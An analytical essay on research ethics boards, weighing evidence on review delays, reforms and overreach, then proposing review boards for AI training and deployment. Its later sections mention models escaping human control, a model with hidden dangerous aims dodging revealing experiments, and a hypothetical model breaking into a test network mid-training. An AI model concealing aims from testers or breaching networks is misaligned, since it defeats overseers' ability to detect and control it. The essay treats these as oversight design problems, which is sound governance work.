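Alexander goes much further than Whitney and Schneider. Alexander estimates that IRBs save "a tiny handful of people per year", while research delays kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year and the system costs $1.6 billion. Alexander calls the range of deaths a low-confidence estimate.

The estimate of lives saved is the weakest part. It draws on Whitney's search for unexpected deaths in research, which found five in 25 years. But those deaths occurred despite IRB review, and the number that review prevented could be much larger or close to zero.

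Alexander's better argument is that Whitney found no real evidence of more such deaths before oversight became stricter in 1998. That is some reason to doubt that the stricter rules saved many lives. However, boards had already been reviewing research for decades by then, so the comparison can't show what would happen without them. A count of known deaths also leaves out abuses that the prospect of review deterred, people who were injured, and people whom researchers studied without their consent.

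Hunter thinks the best evidence of benefit is indirect and comes from a study of committees' decision letters, which show what the committees asked researchers to fix. Most of the harms the committees identified were relatively minor. This finding fits Alexander's view better than the view that boards constantly prevent deaths, but the study can't measure deterrence either.

The $1.6 billion consists of about $100 million for running the boards and $1.5 billion for the delays and paperwork they add to studies. The first figure looks too low. It comes to about $43,000 for each of the roughly 2,300 boards that GAO counted, barely enough to pay one administrator, let alone fund an office the size of Penn's. Alexander doesn't explain the calculation behind the $1.5 billion.

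Alexander mentions an estimate by Australian cancer doctors that delays to cancer trials cause 60 deaths a year. The doctors started from the 36,000 Australians who die of cancer annually and assumed that survival improves by about 1 percent a year, which saves 360 people. Ethics review of one trial had taken about two months, or a sixth of a year, and a sixth of 360 is 60. The estimate assumes that research produces all of the improvement and that review delays all of that research by two months.

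Alexander attributes 6,000 deaths to a six-month delay in the ISIS-2 trial, but Whitney and Schneider's calculation assumes eight months, and a six-month delay would give about 4,900. Those deaths also came from a single delay, so they can't support an annual figure unless equally important trials are similarly delayed every year, and Whitney and Schneider describe ISIS-2 as unusual.

The last claim is that IRBs probably killed tens of thousands of people by blocking trials that would have deliberately exposed volunteers to Covid to test vaccines. Alexander gives no calculation for this. To support the claim, one would have to show that IRBs stopped the trials and that the trials would have brought vaccines to people sooner.

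The Australian method provides a check on the national range. About three million Americans die each year. If research reduces that number by 1 percent annually, a one-year delay means about 30,000 additional deaths a year. For Alexander's lower figure to be right, review would have to delay medical progress by four months, and for his upper figure, by more than three years.

The lower end of Alexander's range, four months, is possible because new drugs usually go through three phases of trials and review can delay each phase. But it is a generous guess, since some of the fall in deaths comes from other things, such as less smoking, and many useful studies get approval quickly. Nothing in the measured review times supports the upper end, three years, which is longer than even IFP's worst case.

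Hunter has two further objections to estimates like these. The first is that most trials don't find a treatment that saves lives, so delaying them causes no deaths. This is a good reason not to multiply the ISIS-2 result by the number of trials. Whitney and Schneider propose adding up the lives lost to delay only in trials that reduced deaths, using each trial's own delay and benefit, but they did not do this calculation.

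Estimates of the lives lost to delay would need a measured benefit for every trial they counted. In 2002, OHRP halted a trial of how much fluid to give patients on ventilators. The halt lasted about a year, though two expert panels supported the researchers. Alexander, for example, attributes thousands of deaths to this halt but doesn't say how many lives the better approach saved, so readers can't check the claim.

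Hunter's second objection is that researchers work on other things while they wait, so review barely reduces the total amount of research. That may be true, but it doesn't refute the argument about delay, because researchers could complete just as many trials each year while patients wait longer for each result.

Unnecessary delay to a successful trial can cause deaths, and could cause thousands of them if the disease is common and deadly, but no reliable national total exists.

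### One board for many sites

Hunter and IFP disagree about how much harm review does, but both want to stop several boards from reviewing the same study. Silberman and Kahn also thought this duplication was probably a burden. Since 2018, NIH has required the studies it funds at more than one American site to use a single IRB.

A hospital must agree in writing before it can rely on another institution's board. *The SMART IRB platform* (Cobb, Witte and colleagues, 2019) explains that these agreements had multiplied across states and research networks until their number became a problem. SMART IRB provides one agreement that institutions across the country can use.

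INVESTED, a trial comparing two flu vaccines in patients with serious heart conditions, tested the arrangement. According to IFP, sites that handed review to the central board got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 days for sites that did not. They also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work because the process was unfamiliar, and some still did part of the review themselves. The extra costs may shrink as staff get used to the process, but a hospital that keeps repeating the review will lose much of the benefit.

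Central review isn't always faster. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* follows a brain injury study through boards in many countries. Approval took a median of 138 days where a central board was involved and 50 days where a local board could approve the study alone. In some countries, the central board's approval didn't count at other hospitals until their own boards had done another extensive review. The median there was 189 days, compared with 98 days where one central approval covered the whole country. These figures suggest that adding a central board without removing the local ones makes delay worse, but they don't prove that central boards are slow, because the countries differ in other ways too.

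The FDA has been slow to adopt the same requirement for the trials it regulates. In September 2022 it proposed a rule, *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research*, that would require American institutions taking part in the same study to rely on one board. In its economic analysis, the FDA expected the rule to require at least $165 million of spending in at least one year. WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes* says the agency had planned to issue the final rule in January 2026. WCG is a large independent board and could gain business from the change.

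Yet in June 2026 HHS wrote only that the FDA "is considering rulemaking" on the use of a single IRB. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that rulemaking can take more than a year. No final rule had appeared by early December.

The rule would mainly affect trials without federal funding, because federally funded trials usually need a single IRB already. It may save less time than its supporters hope, since many drug companies already use independent boards. It would also give those companies more control over review. WCG expects the company paying for a trial to choose the board, and a hospital that objected would have to accept that choice or stay out of the trial.

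HHS has also identified a simpler way to save time, which is to start IRB review earlier. Some boards don't begin reviewing a drug trial until the company's application to the FDA takes effect after 30 days. According to Ropes & Gray, the FDA has proposed a pilot in which outside institutions would help companies begin IRB review while they are still working on that application. This could save weeks without lowering the boards' standards or reducing their authority, though boards might have to review a protocol again if the FDA asks for changes.

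### Letting researchers choose

IFP wants to let federally funded researchers choose their own IRB. Universities usually require them to use the university's board, even though federal rules don't. Under IFP's proposal, a university would have to accept any registered outside board the researcher picked. The university could still decline to host a study for practical reasons, such as a lack of staff, but not because it disagreed with the board's ethical judgment. If it thought the board had approved something unethical, it could complain to federal officials, and the study would pause while they investigated.

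IFP would also have researchers pay for review directly from their grants, so that they see what it costs. Universities usually pay for their boards out of the overhead on grants, which makes review look free to researchers. IFP compared the fees that 44 universities charge companies with those of three independent boards and found them broadly similar, though the independent boards charged more for continuing review.

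Boards might compete for university researchers by being lenient, as some experts already fear they do for drug companies. IFP replies that every board must follow the same federal rules, that a failed audit could threaten a board's business, and that independent boards already review many company trials. It also argues that an outside board is less likely to give in to a powerful professor, and that boards reviewing thousands of studies learn to spot problems.

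The point about powerful professors is good, especially after what happened at Penn. The argument about audits is weaker, since a lenient board with tidy records could pass one. IFP suggests requiring accreditation and doing more spot checks. But it rejects other reforms, arguing that the government lacks the capacity to monitor thousands of institutions, and OHRP's inspection record supports this. Checking a few large independent boards would be easier, provided researchers mostly chose those boards.

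Letting researchers choose their board could also weaken the veto. If a researcher takes a refused study to a second board, the university can currently decline to rely on that board, but IFP's proposal would remove this check. One way to allow faster review and still protect the veto would be to let researchers choose a board before they submit but require them to stay with it, or at least to show any later board the earlier refusal and the reasons for it.

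## Complaints that boards reach too far

Many researchers complain that boards interfere in matters that are none of their business, and faster reviews would not satisfy them. A board may review work that carries little risk, such as a survey about grammar, or demand changes that protect nobody. It may also judge whether research is worth doing, or whether people will find it offensive, when the researcher thinks it should only ask whether the subjects are safe.

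Boards are more to blame for some of these problems than for others. The Common Rule covers a lot of low-risk research, so a board that reviews an interview study may only be doing its duty. Demanding pointless changes is more clearly the board's own fault. Judging a study's worth is partly a duty too, since members must weigh the risks against the importance of the knowledge. But if a study carries almost no risk, almost any useful knowledge justifies it, and a board that still insists on a better study has gone too far. A board also goes too far if it refuses a study because the findings might be politically unwelcome, since members should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings.

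### What researchers and board members report

In a 2012 faculty survey on the National Academies' website, 3,897 researchers rated how much time IRB tasks took from their research, from 1 (none) to 5 (very much). Preparing protocols and consent forms averaged 3.5, and making the changes reviewers asked for averaged 3.0. These scores don't measure how much of the time was wasted, because a dangerous trial should take time to prepare. IFP reports that researchers surveyed support the ethical principles behind review but consider the process arbitrary and restrictive.

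Researchers' opinions of ethics review are much better documented than those of the people they study. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covers 198 papers on ethics review, of which 37 explored researchers' views and seven studied research participants.

People with a grievance are also more likely to answer a survey about boards. In *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*, 149 people began the survey and 71 finished it. The response rate is unknown because nobody knew how many people had received the invitation. Anecdotes are self-selected in a similar way. After Scott Alexander published an account of a failed study, readers sent in their own, some of which appear in *Highlights From The Comments On My IRB Nightmare* (2017). One came from a Canadian emergency doctor whose trainee had wanted only to monitor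 patients' breathing during treatment. A researcher who submits a project to some IRB every month or so, and has never had one refused or substantially changed, has less of a story to tell. The bad experiences can be true and still be a poor guide to how common such experiences are.

In *The Ethics Police* (2011), Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, asked the boards for their side of these complaints. He approached the leaders of 60 boards, taking every fourth institution from a list of the 240 with the most NIH funding. He interviewed 46 people from 34 institutions by telephone for two hours each. Most were chairs or administrators, and only seven were ordinary members.

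Many board members denied having much power, saying they merely followed the regulations or that their process was open and unbiased. One chair said her board could forbid a study but never had. This is limited reassurance, because her board reviewed almost nothing but minimal-risk social science. Klitzman replies that boards interpret the same regulations differently, so they have discretion whether or not they notice it.

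Board members complained that researchers blamed them for delays that began in the contracts office or with a late application, and that confidentiality kept them from answering in public. But one also admitted that some researchers avoid studying vulnerable groups to escape review, and said, for example, that nobody could do an observational study of bullying in a schoolyard. This admission is better evidence than the same complaint from a researcher, because board members have little reason to exaggerate the harm they do.

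Klitzman did not interview researchers at these institutions or watch the boards at work, and his sample left out smaller institutions. His interviews show how board members think about their power but not how often they misuse it.

### Alexander's questionnaire

*My IRB Nightmare* (2017) is Alexander's humorous account of trying to do a small study as a trainee psychiatrist. It is one person's story, and a copy on the forum LessWrong opens with a warning that Alexander pieced it together from memory years later and may have made mistakes.

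Doctors at Alexander's hospital used a short questionnaire to screen patients for bipolar disorder, and some treated a positive result as a diagnosis. Alexander suspected this mislabelled many patients. He planned to give the questionnaire to about 100 new inpatients over three months and compare the results with a senior doctor's diagnosis. The hospital's doctors could already use the questionnaire in ordinary care without asking a board.

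The application was 22 pages long. The board wanted the consent form to show the study's title, which would have told patients what the questions were meant to detect. It also wanted a list of risks, though Alexander couldn't think of any real ones. Patients had to sign in pen, but the psychiatric ward allowed them only pencils. The board took two and a half months to approve a colleague who would be asking the same questions. Later it required a separate consent form before the doctors could use their own diagnoses in their research.

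After two years the team had about 70 usable results. An auditor then found 27 faults, including the pencil signatures. The team would have needed the board's approval to correct each one, and they gave up instead.

If the account is accurate, the board put a nearly harmless study through a demanding review and insisted on changes that protected nobody. It is hard to see how requiring a pen would have made a patient safer. But the board had good reason to care about consent, because psychiatric inpatients may find it hard to refuse their own doctor. Some of the trouble had other causes. The hospital, not the board, had banned pens. Only three patients joined in the first week instead of the expected ten, and other trainees forgot about the study or mixed up the consent forms. The auditor found 27 faults but thought that was a fairly good result and didn't try to close the study.

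Alexander and the senior doctor then did two studies designed to avoid the IRB. The studies won prizes at a regional competition, but neither tested the questionnaire. A count of published studies would miss this loss, because the researchers kept doing studies but dropped the question that mattered most to them.

### Four objections to the boards' authority

Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials designed the rules for medical experiments and then imposed them on the social sciences without good evidence that they were needed. A patient can't judge the dangers of a new drug without a doctor's help, but someone giving an interview usually knows what their story might reveal and can stop talking. A requirement to minimise harm to subjects also doesn't fit the work of historians and journalists, who may intend to damage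 a subject's reputation, for instance by exposing an official's misconduct.

Schrag's argument is persuasive for interviews with people who know they are being interviewed, but weaker for covert experiments. The Zurich researchers used no drugs or needles, but they deceived people who had never agreed to take part. How a study treats people is therefore a better guide to whether it needs review than the researcher's department.

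Philip Hamburger, a legal scholar, objects on constitutional grounds. *The New Censorship* (2004) compares IRBs to the old English system of press licensing, which required printers to get permission before publishing. The First Amendment bars that kind of control even where the government may punish harmful speech afterwards. Asking people questions and publishing the answers is speech, so in Hamburger's view the government can't make researchers get a licence for it, either directly or as a condition of university funding.

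Defenders can reply that boards control how researchers treat people, not what they publish, and that injecting someone with a drug is not speech. They can also say that a university is free to turn down federal money. The reply about drugs is a good one because a trial can do harm that no later penalty will undo, such as the death of Ellen Roche in the Hopkins asthma study. But when a study consists only of conversation, the research is much harder to separate from the speech, and punishing researchers who break a confidence may be enough.

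Carl Schneider, the legal scholar who helped estimate the deaths from delay in the ISIS-2 trial, thinks boards have too much unchecked discretion. According to a review of his book *The Censor's Hand*, quoted in *My IRB Nightmare*, he argues that research is not especially dangerous, so review has little harm to prevent. He also argues that boards interfere with research methods their members may not understand, that they don't have to give reasons, that their decisions can't be appealed, and that they get hardly any federal supervision.

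Like Alexander's estimate of lives saved, the claim about danger relies largely on research that boards had already reviewed. The claim about reasons is too broad, since boards must explain a refusal and let the researcher respond, although the response goes to the same board. Klitzman notes that people can take a complaint about a police officer to a higher authority, while researchers have no established equivalent. He suggests letting them appeal to an independent body, perhaps another IRB. If a second board heard the appeal, the institution's own leaders still could not overrule a refusal.

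Schneider objects that boards have too much freedom, and the sociologist Sarah Babb seems to make the opposite complaint. According to IFP's summary, her *Regulating Human Research* argues that rigid paperwork has gradually displaced ethical judgement since the shutdowns around 2000.

Both can be right, because federal rules are detailed about records but vague about how much risk is reasonable. A board can therefore invent a demand, and its staff may then be afraid to drop it in case an inspector asks about it. This would also explain how Klitzman's interviewees could use their discretion while sincerely believing they were only following regulations. Still, more attention to paperwork doesn't always mean less to judgement, and the Hopkins boards had neglected both before Roche's death.

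Boards' caution about consent forms can harm the patients it is meant to protect. Susan Morgan, who studies communication about clinical trials at the University of Miami, told the medical writer Kusterbeck that boards want every conceivable risk described in detail but discourage researchers from mentioning benefits. Patients may then turn down a trial they would have joined if they had understood it. Consent forms should describe benefits accurately rather than omit them, though boards have reason to be wary of promised benefits, since a sick person can easily mistake an experiment for treatment.

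### What boards do for participants

*Yet another IRB horror story* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, drew replies from both sides. One researcher had wanted to survey college graduates anonymously about which grammar errors bothered them, and to thank them with a 10 percent discount at a bookshop. The board called percentage discounts coercive and insisted on a coupon for a fixed amount, which the bookshop's software could not provide. The researcher gave up on the survey and on all research with people.

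Another commenter, who had served on IRBs for 21 years, defended them. In this person's experience, dangerous research came from naive researchers who had deceived themselves and didn't see the problem, and rarely from bad people. This is a better argument for review than comparing researchers to Nazi doctors, because it applies to honest researchers too. The commenter had also given colleagues voluntary help with fixing their protocols before submission, and most of these protocols then passed quickly.

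Some research subjects have found boards useful in a way that critics rarely consider. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, many of the tasks are academic surveys. A researcher who rejects a worker's answers doesn't have to pay for them. The rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, and workers whose rating falls much below 98 percent lose access to many other tasks.

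Two former workers say that Amazon would not settle these disputes, so if the researcher would not listen, a worker could only complain to the IRB at the researcher's university. Sometimes just mentioning the board was enough. One of the two workers, whose only income at the time came from the site, recalled researchers rejecting work in bulk because they no longer wanted the data.

Two people's memories can't show how often boards helped. One of the two also thought some of the offending researchers were students who didn't understand the site. And a university could set up a complaints office without giving it a veto over research. But the workers' experience shows that a survey with no physical risk can still cost people money they need, and that those people may have no other way to hold the researcher to account.

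### What the revised Common Rule exempted

Federal officials accepted part of the critics' case. In 2011, according to IFP, the health department acknowledged that some boards tend to overestimate risks. In 2015, officials proposed excluding several kinds of low-risk work from the Common Rule, so that it would need no review. Walch-Patterson (2020), in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, explains that they dropped the idea after commenters asked who would decide that an exclusion applied and how anyone would document it. The final rule, published in 2017, instead narrowed the definition of research and widened the exemptions. It took effect in July 2018, according to *Getting Interdisciplinary Teams into the Field*, and institutions had to comply from 21 January 2019.

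The table draws on Walch-Patterson, the Congressional Research Service and a later study by Min-Fu Tsan.

| Kind of work | Before the revision | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Oral history, journalism, biography, literary criticism and legal or historical scholarship | No explicit exclusion | Not research under the rule if it focuses on the particular people it describes |
| Surveys and interviews with identifiable answers that could harm someone if they leaked | Usually not exempt | Exempt if a limited IRB review finds the privacy safeguards adequate |
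| Brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand | Usually not exempt | Exempt, sometimes after a limited review |
| New research on stored samples or data that identify people | New consent, a waiver or removal of identifiers | Also exempt if people gave "broad consent" to future research and a limited review confirms it |
| Low-risk studies approved by expedited review | Review at least once a year | Usually no yearly review |
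| Projects to improve the quality of care | No explicit exclusion | Still no explicit exclusion |

History, Schrag's field, gained the most. A historian who interviews a former mayor about the mayor's career no longer needs a board's approval under the Common Rule. A sociologist who interviews 50 mayors to draw general conclusions is still doing research under the rule, though the study will often be exempt. Some mild experiments that used to need review may now be exempt too. The medical writer Evans gives the example of testing signs that encourage office workers to take the stairs.

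Alexander's study might have been easier to approve under the revised rule. Its answers were identifiable and sensitive, so the old exemption for surveys would not have covered it, but a limited review of the privacy safeguards could now be enough. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, would still have required patients' permission to use their diagnoses for research unless a board waived that requirement.

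The revision did less for projects like the Michigan checklist. The 2015 proposal would have excluded work to improve the quality of care, but the final rule dropped that exclusion, so hospitals still have to decide when an improvement project becomes research.

### Whether the burden fell

*Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) gives the clearest figures, based on records from more than 100 veterans' research centres. Exempt studies rose from 6.1 percent of active protocols in 2016 to 21.9 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share of audited protocols that needed continuing review fell from 83 percent to 47 percent.

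Tsan concludes that the revision markedly reduced the burden on low-risk research. That is probably right for yearly reviews, but Tsan counted protocols and did not measure working hours. An exemption saves little time if a researcher has to fill in a long form to get it. Coastal Carolina University, for example, requires IRB submission even for studies that may qualify as exempt.

The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) finds that limited review added to the burden by introducing new forms and procedures, and that boards have applied the wider exemptions inconsistently. Walch-Patterson had anticipated this problem. If a survey collects names but says too little about privacy, a reviewer could reasonably either ask for more information or give the study expedited review. A cautious board can therefore review many studies much as it did before the exemptions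 were widened.

The requirement that multi-site studies use a single IRB has also disappointed some researchers. *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, an opinion piece by a critic of ethics review, quotes a later study's finding that the policy often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it".

Tsan also argues that the revision weakened protection. The share of audited consent forms that were missing or unsigned rose from 0.03 percent in 2016 to 0.12 percent in 2024, and missing HIPAA permissions rose from 0.56 to 0.85 percent. Serious, unexpected harms caused by research showed no clear trend.

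The evidence that the revised rule caused these changes is weak. The share of missing consent forms had already reached about 0.1 percent in the year to May 2018, before the rule took effect, so the rule can't explain most of the increase. The rate then peaked in 2021, when the pandemic may have made signatures harder to collect. Tsan had no comparison group of hospitals under the old rule. The veterans' figures show little sign that lighter review of low-risk studies injured more people, though they come from one hospital system and include few serious harms of any kind.

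## Proposals for review boards over AI training and deployment

The Common Rule protects the people researchers study. A company that trains an AI model on text it has already collected may not be studying anyone, so people who propose an AI review board have to decide whom it should protect. The board could protect the people a system affects, the public, or even the AI systems themselves. The choice affects what triggers a review, what the board's members consider, and whether their decisions are binding.

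### People affected by a system

Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas for expert boards modelled on IRBs and the FDA. They argue that lawmakers can't list in advance everything a fast-changing technology will be able to do. Medicine had the same problem in the twentieth century and, in their account, responded with expert boards that applied broad ethical principles and built on their own earlier decisions.

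The proposed expert boards would work within the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems into tiers by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. The tiers would stay, but the boards would decide where each system belongs, guided by precedent instead of a fixed list. Placing a system among the uses that the Act bans would presumably amount to a binding refusal. Any other tier would only change what the company had to do before selling the system.

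The proposal also replaces the human subject with a broader "object of research", which covers the people who use a system, the people it acts on, and whole populations affected when many organisations adopt it. For example, software that ranks job applicants affects the recruiters who use it and the applicants it ranks, but if most large employers buy the same product, people with unusual careers may struggle to find work anywhere. An IRB reviewing a trial of this software would protect the people in the trial and should not consider later effects on the job market, whereas a board under the proposal would have to consider them.

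This fills a gap, but it takes away informed consent, the task IRBs know best. Boards spend much of their time on it, and nobody can ask an entire job market for consent. Members would have to rely more on weighing risks against benefits, which the boards that Lidz's team recorded often failed to do.

Llopis and his co-authors say the medical system successfully accommodated unforeseen inventions, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. This shows the system is flexible, but GAO found that nobody had measured how well it protects people. Boards can follow precedent only if they can read each other's decisions. Simon Whitney, in a comment republished by Astral Codex Ten, points out that IRBs decide in private, so neither other boards nor the public can see whether a refusal was right. AI boards would need to publish at least their reasons, and companies would probably object to revealing what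 they plan to sell.

In 2021 Reid Blackman, a philosopher who advises companies on ethics, urged companies that use AI to set up their own IRBs to review it. A company could give such a board a veto over its products, but unless a law required the board, the company could abolish it for rejecting a product.

### The public at large

A frontier model might harm many people who never use it. The main examples in Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) are biological weapons and sophisticated cyberattacks.

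Proposals to protect the public therefore concentrate on the most capable models, and they mostly copy the FDA rather than IRBs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts about applying the FDA's methods to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

A new drug trial in the United States usually needs both the FDA's permission and an IRB's approval. The main federal proposals of 2026 would give AI a counterpart to the FDA but leave the decision to officials rather than a voting committee. The table compares six of them, using ARI's own blueprint and the accounts in Wilkins (2026), *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*; Khan (2026), *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*; and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*. CAISI is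 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

| Proposal | What triggers review | Who decides | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Work on "advanced" AI | The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Denies the company a permit |
| ARI's blueprint | Being a large developer, with extra powers in an emergency | A federal regulator, then a court | Halts development or use, at first for 72 hours |
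| Anthropic's framework | Deployment | The government | Blocks or reverses deployment |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release | CAISI tests but does not decide | Nothing, because CAISI cannot block release |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Blocks release |
| SAFE AI Act | Deployment inside or outside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Blocks release |

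The Ban Superintelligence Act comes closest to requiring approval before training. As Wilkins describes it, the head of the new department could define "advanced" AI and change the definition as the technology improved. Companies would have to open their computer systems and data centres to the department, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. But a permit to work on advanced AI may be more like a Federalwide Assurance, which covers a whole institution, than an IRB's approval of one study, so the department might not decide on each training run.

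ARI's blueprint relies mainly on safety standards, with federal examiners checking compliance. The standards would cover weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that escape human control. If a danger arose that the standards did not cover, senior officials could order a halt at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

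An IRB can refuse a study without proving that it is dangerous, whereas under ARI's emergency power the government would have to prove its case within days. That requirement protects companies from arbitrary orders, but evidence of imminent harm may be hard to find before a model is finished. ARI partly addresses this problem by requiring each company to write its own stopping conditions in advance. If the company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they settled the matter.

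Time limits can matter as much as the formal power to refuse. A study cannot start while its IRB is still deciding. But under OpenAI's blueprint, Khan explains, a company could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. A slow review would then let a model through untested. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $100 million a year, so missed deadlines are a realistic worry.

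Some proposals would hand much of the testing to private auditors. Sexton warns that auditors paid by AI companies could become rubber stamps, a worry GAO's experts also had about independent IRBs. ARI's proposal would partly address this. If a good market for auditors developed, each company would eventually have two auditors for each area of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. The government's choice would have less reason to please the company.

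### Bills and release holds in late 2026

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and neither is law. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the stronger of the two, partly because government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. MONITOR would rely on private verification organisations. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them, which could restrain training without a vote on each run. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That power would take effect almost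 immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

The government has already held back models without such a law. In June it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that CNBC's sources said in July that officials were now choosing who got new models, though a White House official denied giving approvals. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result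 de facto licensing. Sexton notes that the government later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic without explaining why. An IRB, by contrast, has to give written reasons when it refuses a study. A company facing one of these holds could not ignore it and had no published standard to meet. MONITOR would at least put the requirement for approval into law.

### The AI systems themselves

A writer on an AI safety forum has proposed an "IRB for AIs" to protect models used in experiments. The writer thinks current models are unlikely to be moral patients, meaning beings whose suffering matters for their own sake, but wants to prepare in case later ones are. The writer also thinks people may someday want to make deals with AI systems whose aims conflict with theirs, and a system that researchers have repeatedly deceived would have less reason to believe the offer.

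Review would cover experiments on a model's behavior and experiments that examine or alter its internal workings, but not training or deployment. The reviewers could be a regulator, an internal company team or outside consultants. They would look for unnecessary harm to the model and suggest ways to reduce it, such as watching for signs of distress and pausing the experiment. The board would not be mandatory, so the company could ignore its advice.

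Consent is the hardest part of the IRB to reproduce for AI models. One option is to let a model refuse a small share of experiments, perhaps ten out of 1,000. That might spare it the worst ones, but a model hiding dangerous aims could refuse the experiments most likely to expose it. Another option is to ask many copies of the model and excuse them all if enough refuse, but copies with the same hidden aim might all refuse the same experiment.

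The author accepts that no model should be able to refuse every experiment, and worries that too much red tape would slow safety research. An advisory board seems reasonable for now, since nobody knows how to tell whether a model can be harmed. But it would do little to protect the public, because a board concerned only with a model's welfare could approve an experiment that endangered people as long as it didn't harm the model.

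### A training run under the IRB rule

If Congress copied section 46.112 of the Common Rule but replaced "research" with "training run", a company's officials could stop a run that its AI review board had approved, but they could not approve a run that the board had not approved.

Congress would need a new test for approval, because the Common Rule's criteria cover risks to research subjects and leave out long-range effects. It could require the board to find that the run was unlikely to cause serious harm to anyone, and that the company could stop the run in time if something went wrong. Congress would also have to decide which benefits count in a run's favour. An IRB considers the importance of the knowledge a study may produce, but a training run mainly produces a product. Board members could reasonably disagree about whether to count the company's revenue, or diseases the model might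 help cure.

For example, a company might want to train a model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days. The head of the training team would send the board a file describing the data, the computers and the abilities the team expects the model to have, based on smaller models it has trained in the same way. For each danger in ARI's blueprint, the file would list the tests the team will run and the result that would make the team stop training. It would also list who may use or copy the unfinished model and describe how the company will protect it from theft.

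The board has nine members, and seven attend, including a non-scientist. Under the Common Rule, approval requires four votes. Three members vote for the plan as submitted, two vote against it, and two abstain because they don't trust the safety tests. The plan fails, even though more members voted for it than against it.

The members then discuss what would change their minds. They ask for people outside the training team to run the safety tests, and for training to stop automatically if a result crosses a limit. They also want to bar staff from using the unfinished model to write the company's own software until the board has seen the model's test results. Otherwise the company could deploy it internally long before the run ended. With these changes, the plan passes by five votes to two.

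The Common Rule's yearly review would be useless for a run that lasts 100 days. The board instead asks to see test results after every 10²⁶ operations, or about every 25 days of training. At each of these points the team saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which training can later resume. The review might then go like this:

| Day | Operations completed | What the tests find | What the board decides |
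|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 × 10²⁶ | No result crosses a limit | Training may continue |
| 50 | 2 × 10²⁶ | The model breaks into a test network that the team expected to be secure | Training stays suspended |
| 64 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Tighter security keeps the model away from outside networks | Training may resume, but staff still may not use the model |
| 89 | 3 × 10²⁶ | No further limit is crossed | Training may continue |
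| 114 | 4 × 10²⁶ | The finished model is ready for fuller testing | Deployment needs a new application |

The suspension delays the training run by 14 days. The team saved a checkpoint, so it keeps its completed work, but the computers may stand idle. If they cost $1 million a day, the pause costs $14 million. A competitor may also release its model first. The chief executive would have a strong motive to get the decision changed.

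On day 50, the chief executive can argue with the review board's members, offer better security, or submit a new plan. They can also cancel the run, even if the review board would let it continue. But neither the chief executive nor the company's directors can order the engineers to resume training. Renaming the run wouldn't help, since a new run would need approval too.

Under a close copy of the Common Rule, the chief executive could still replace the two members who voted no or take the same file to a more lenient board, since the Common Rule forbids neither. Congress could close these gaps by giving members fixed terms and requiring any second board to review the first one's refusal.

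The company would also need a reason to obey. Universities obey IRBs largely because they could lose federal money, and Stanford has similarly tied its grants to a review of AI research. A company that pays for its own training run has no grant to lose, so Congress would have to threaten it with something else, such as fines or a ban on selling the model.

### Which runs should need approval

The company might also avoid the board by making its run smaller. Suppose a run needs approval only above 10²⁶ operations, the figure in ARI's blueprint, and the engineers find a way to train an equally capable model with a fifth of the computation. The run would shrink from 4 × 10²⁶ operations to 8 × 10²⁵, and the company could train an equally dangerous model without review.

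ARI acknowledges that models trained with less computation may eventually match today's frontier models. It first uses its threshold to identify developers, covering those that have started at least one run of that size and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company can't escape coverage just by making its next model more efficient. ARI also wants the regulator to revise the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

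A lower computation threshold would cover more of the efficient runs, but it would also cover inefficient ones that use a lot of computation to produce an unremarkable model. Review based on capability would be better targeted, but before training, the company can only forecast what the model will do. Waiting until deployment allows the model to be tested, but by then the company has a finished model that someone could steal.

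A compromise could borrow the IRB's levels of review. Companies could file a short notice for every run above a low threshold, and a board member could quickly clear those that seemed unlikely to produce a dangerous model. The full board would review the rest, along with any run whose checkpoint tests crossed a limit. The tests would have to continue even for runs that a single member had cleared, because forecasts can miss dangerous behavior. In the imagined run, the team's forecast did not predict that the model would break into the test network on day 50.

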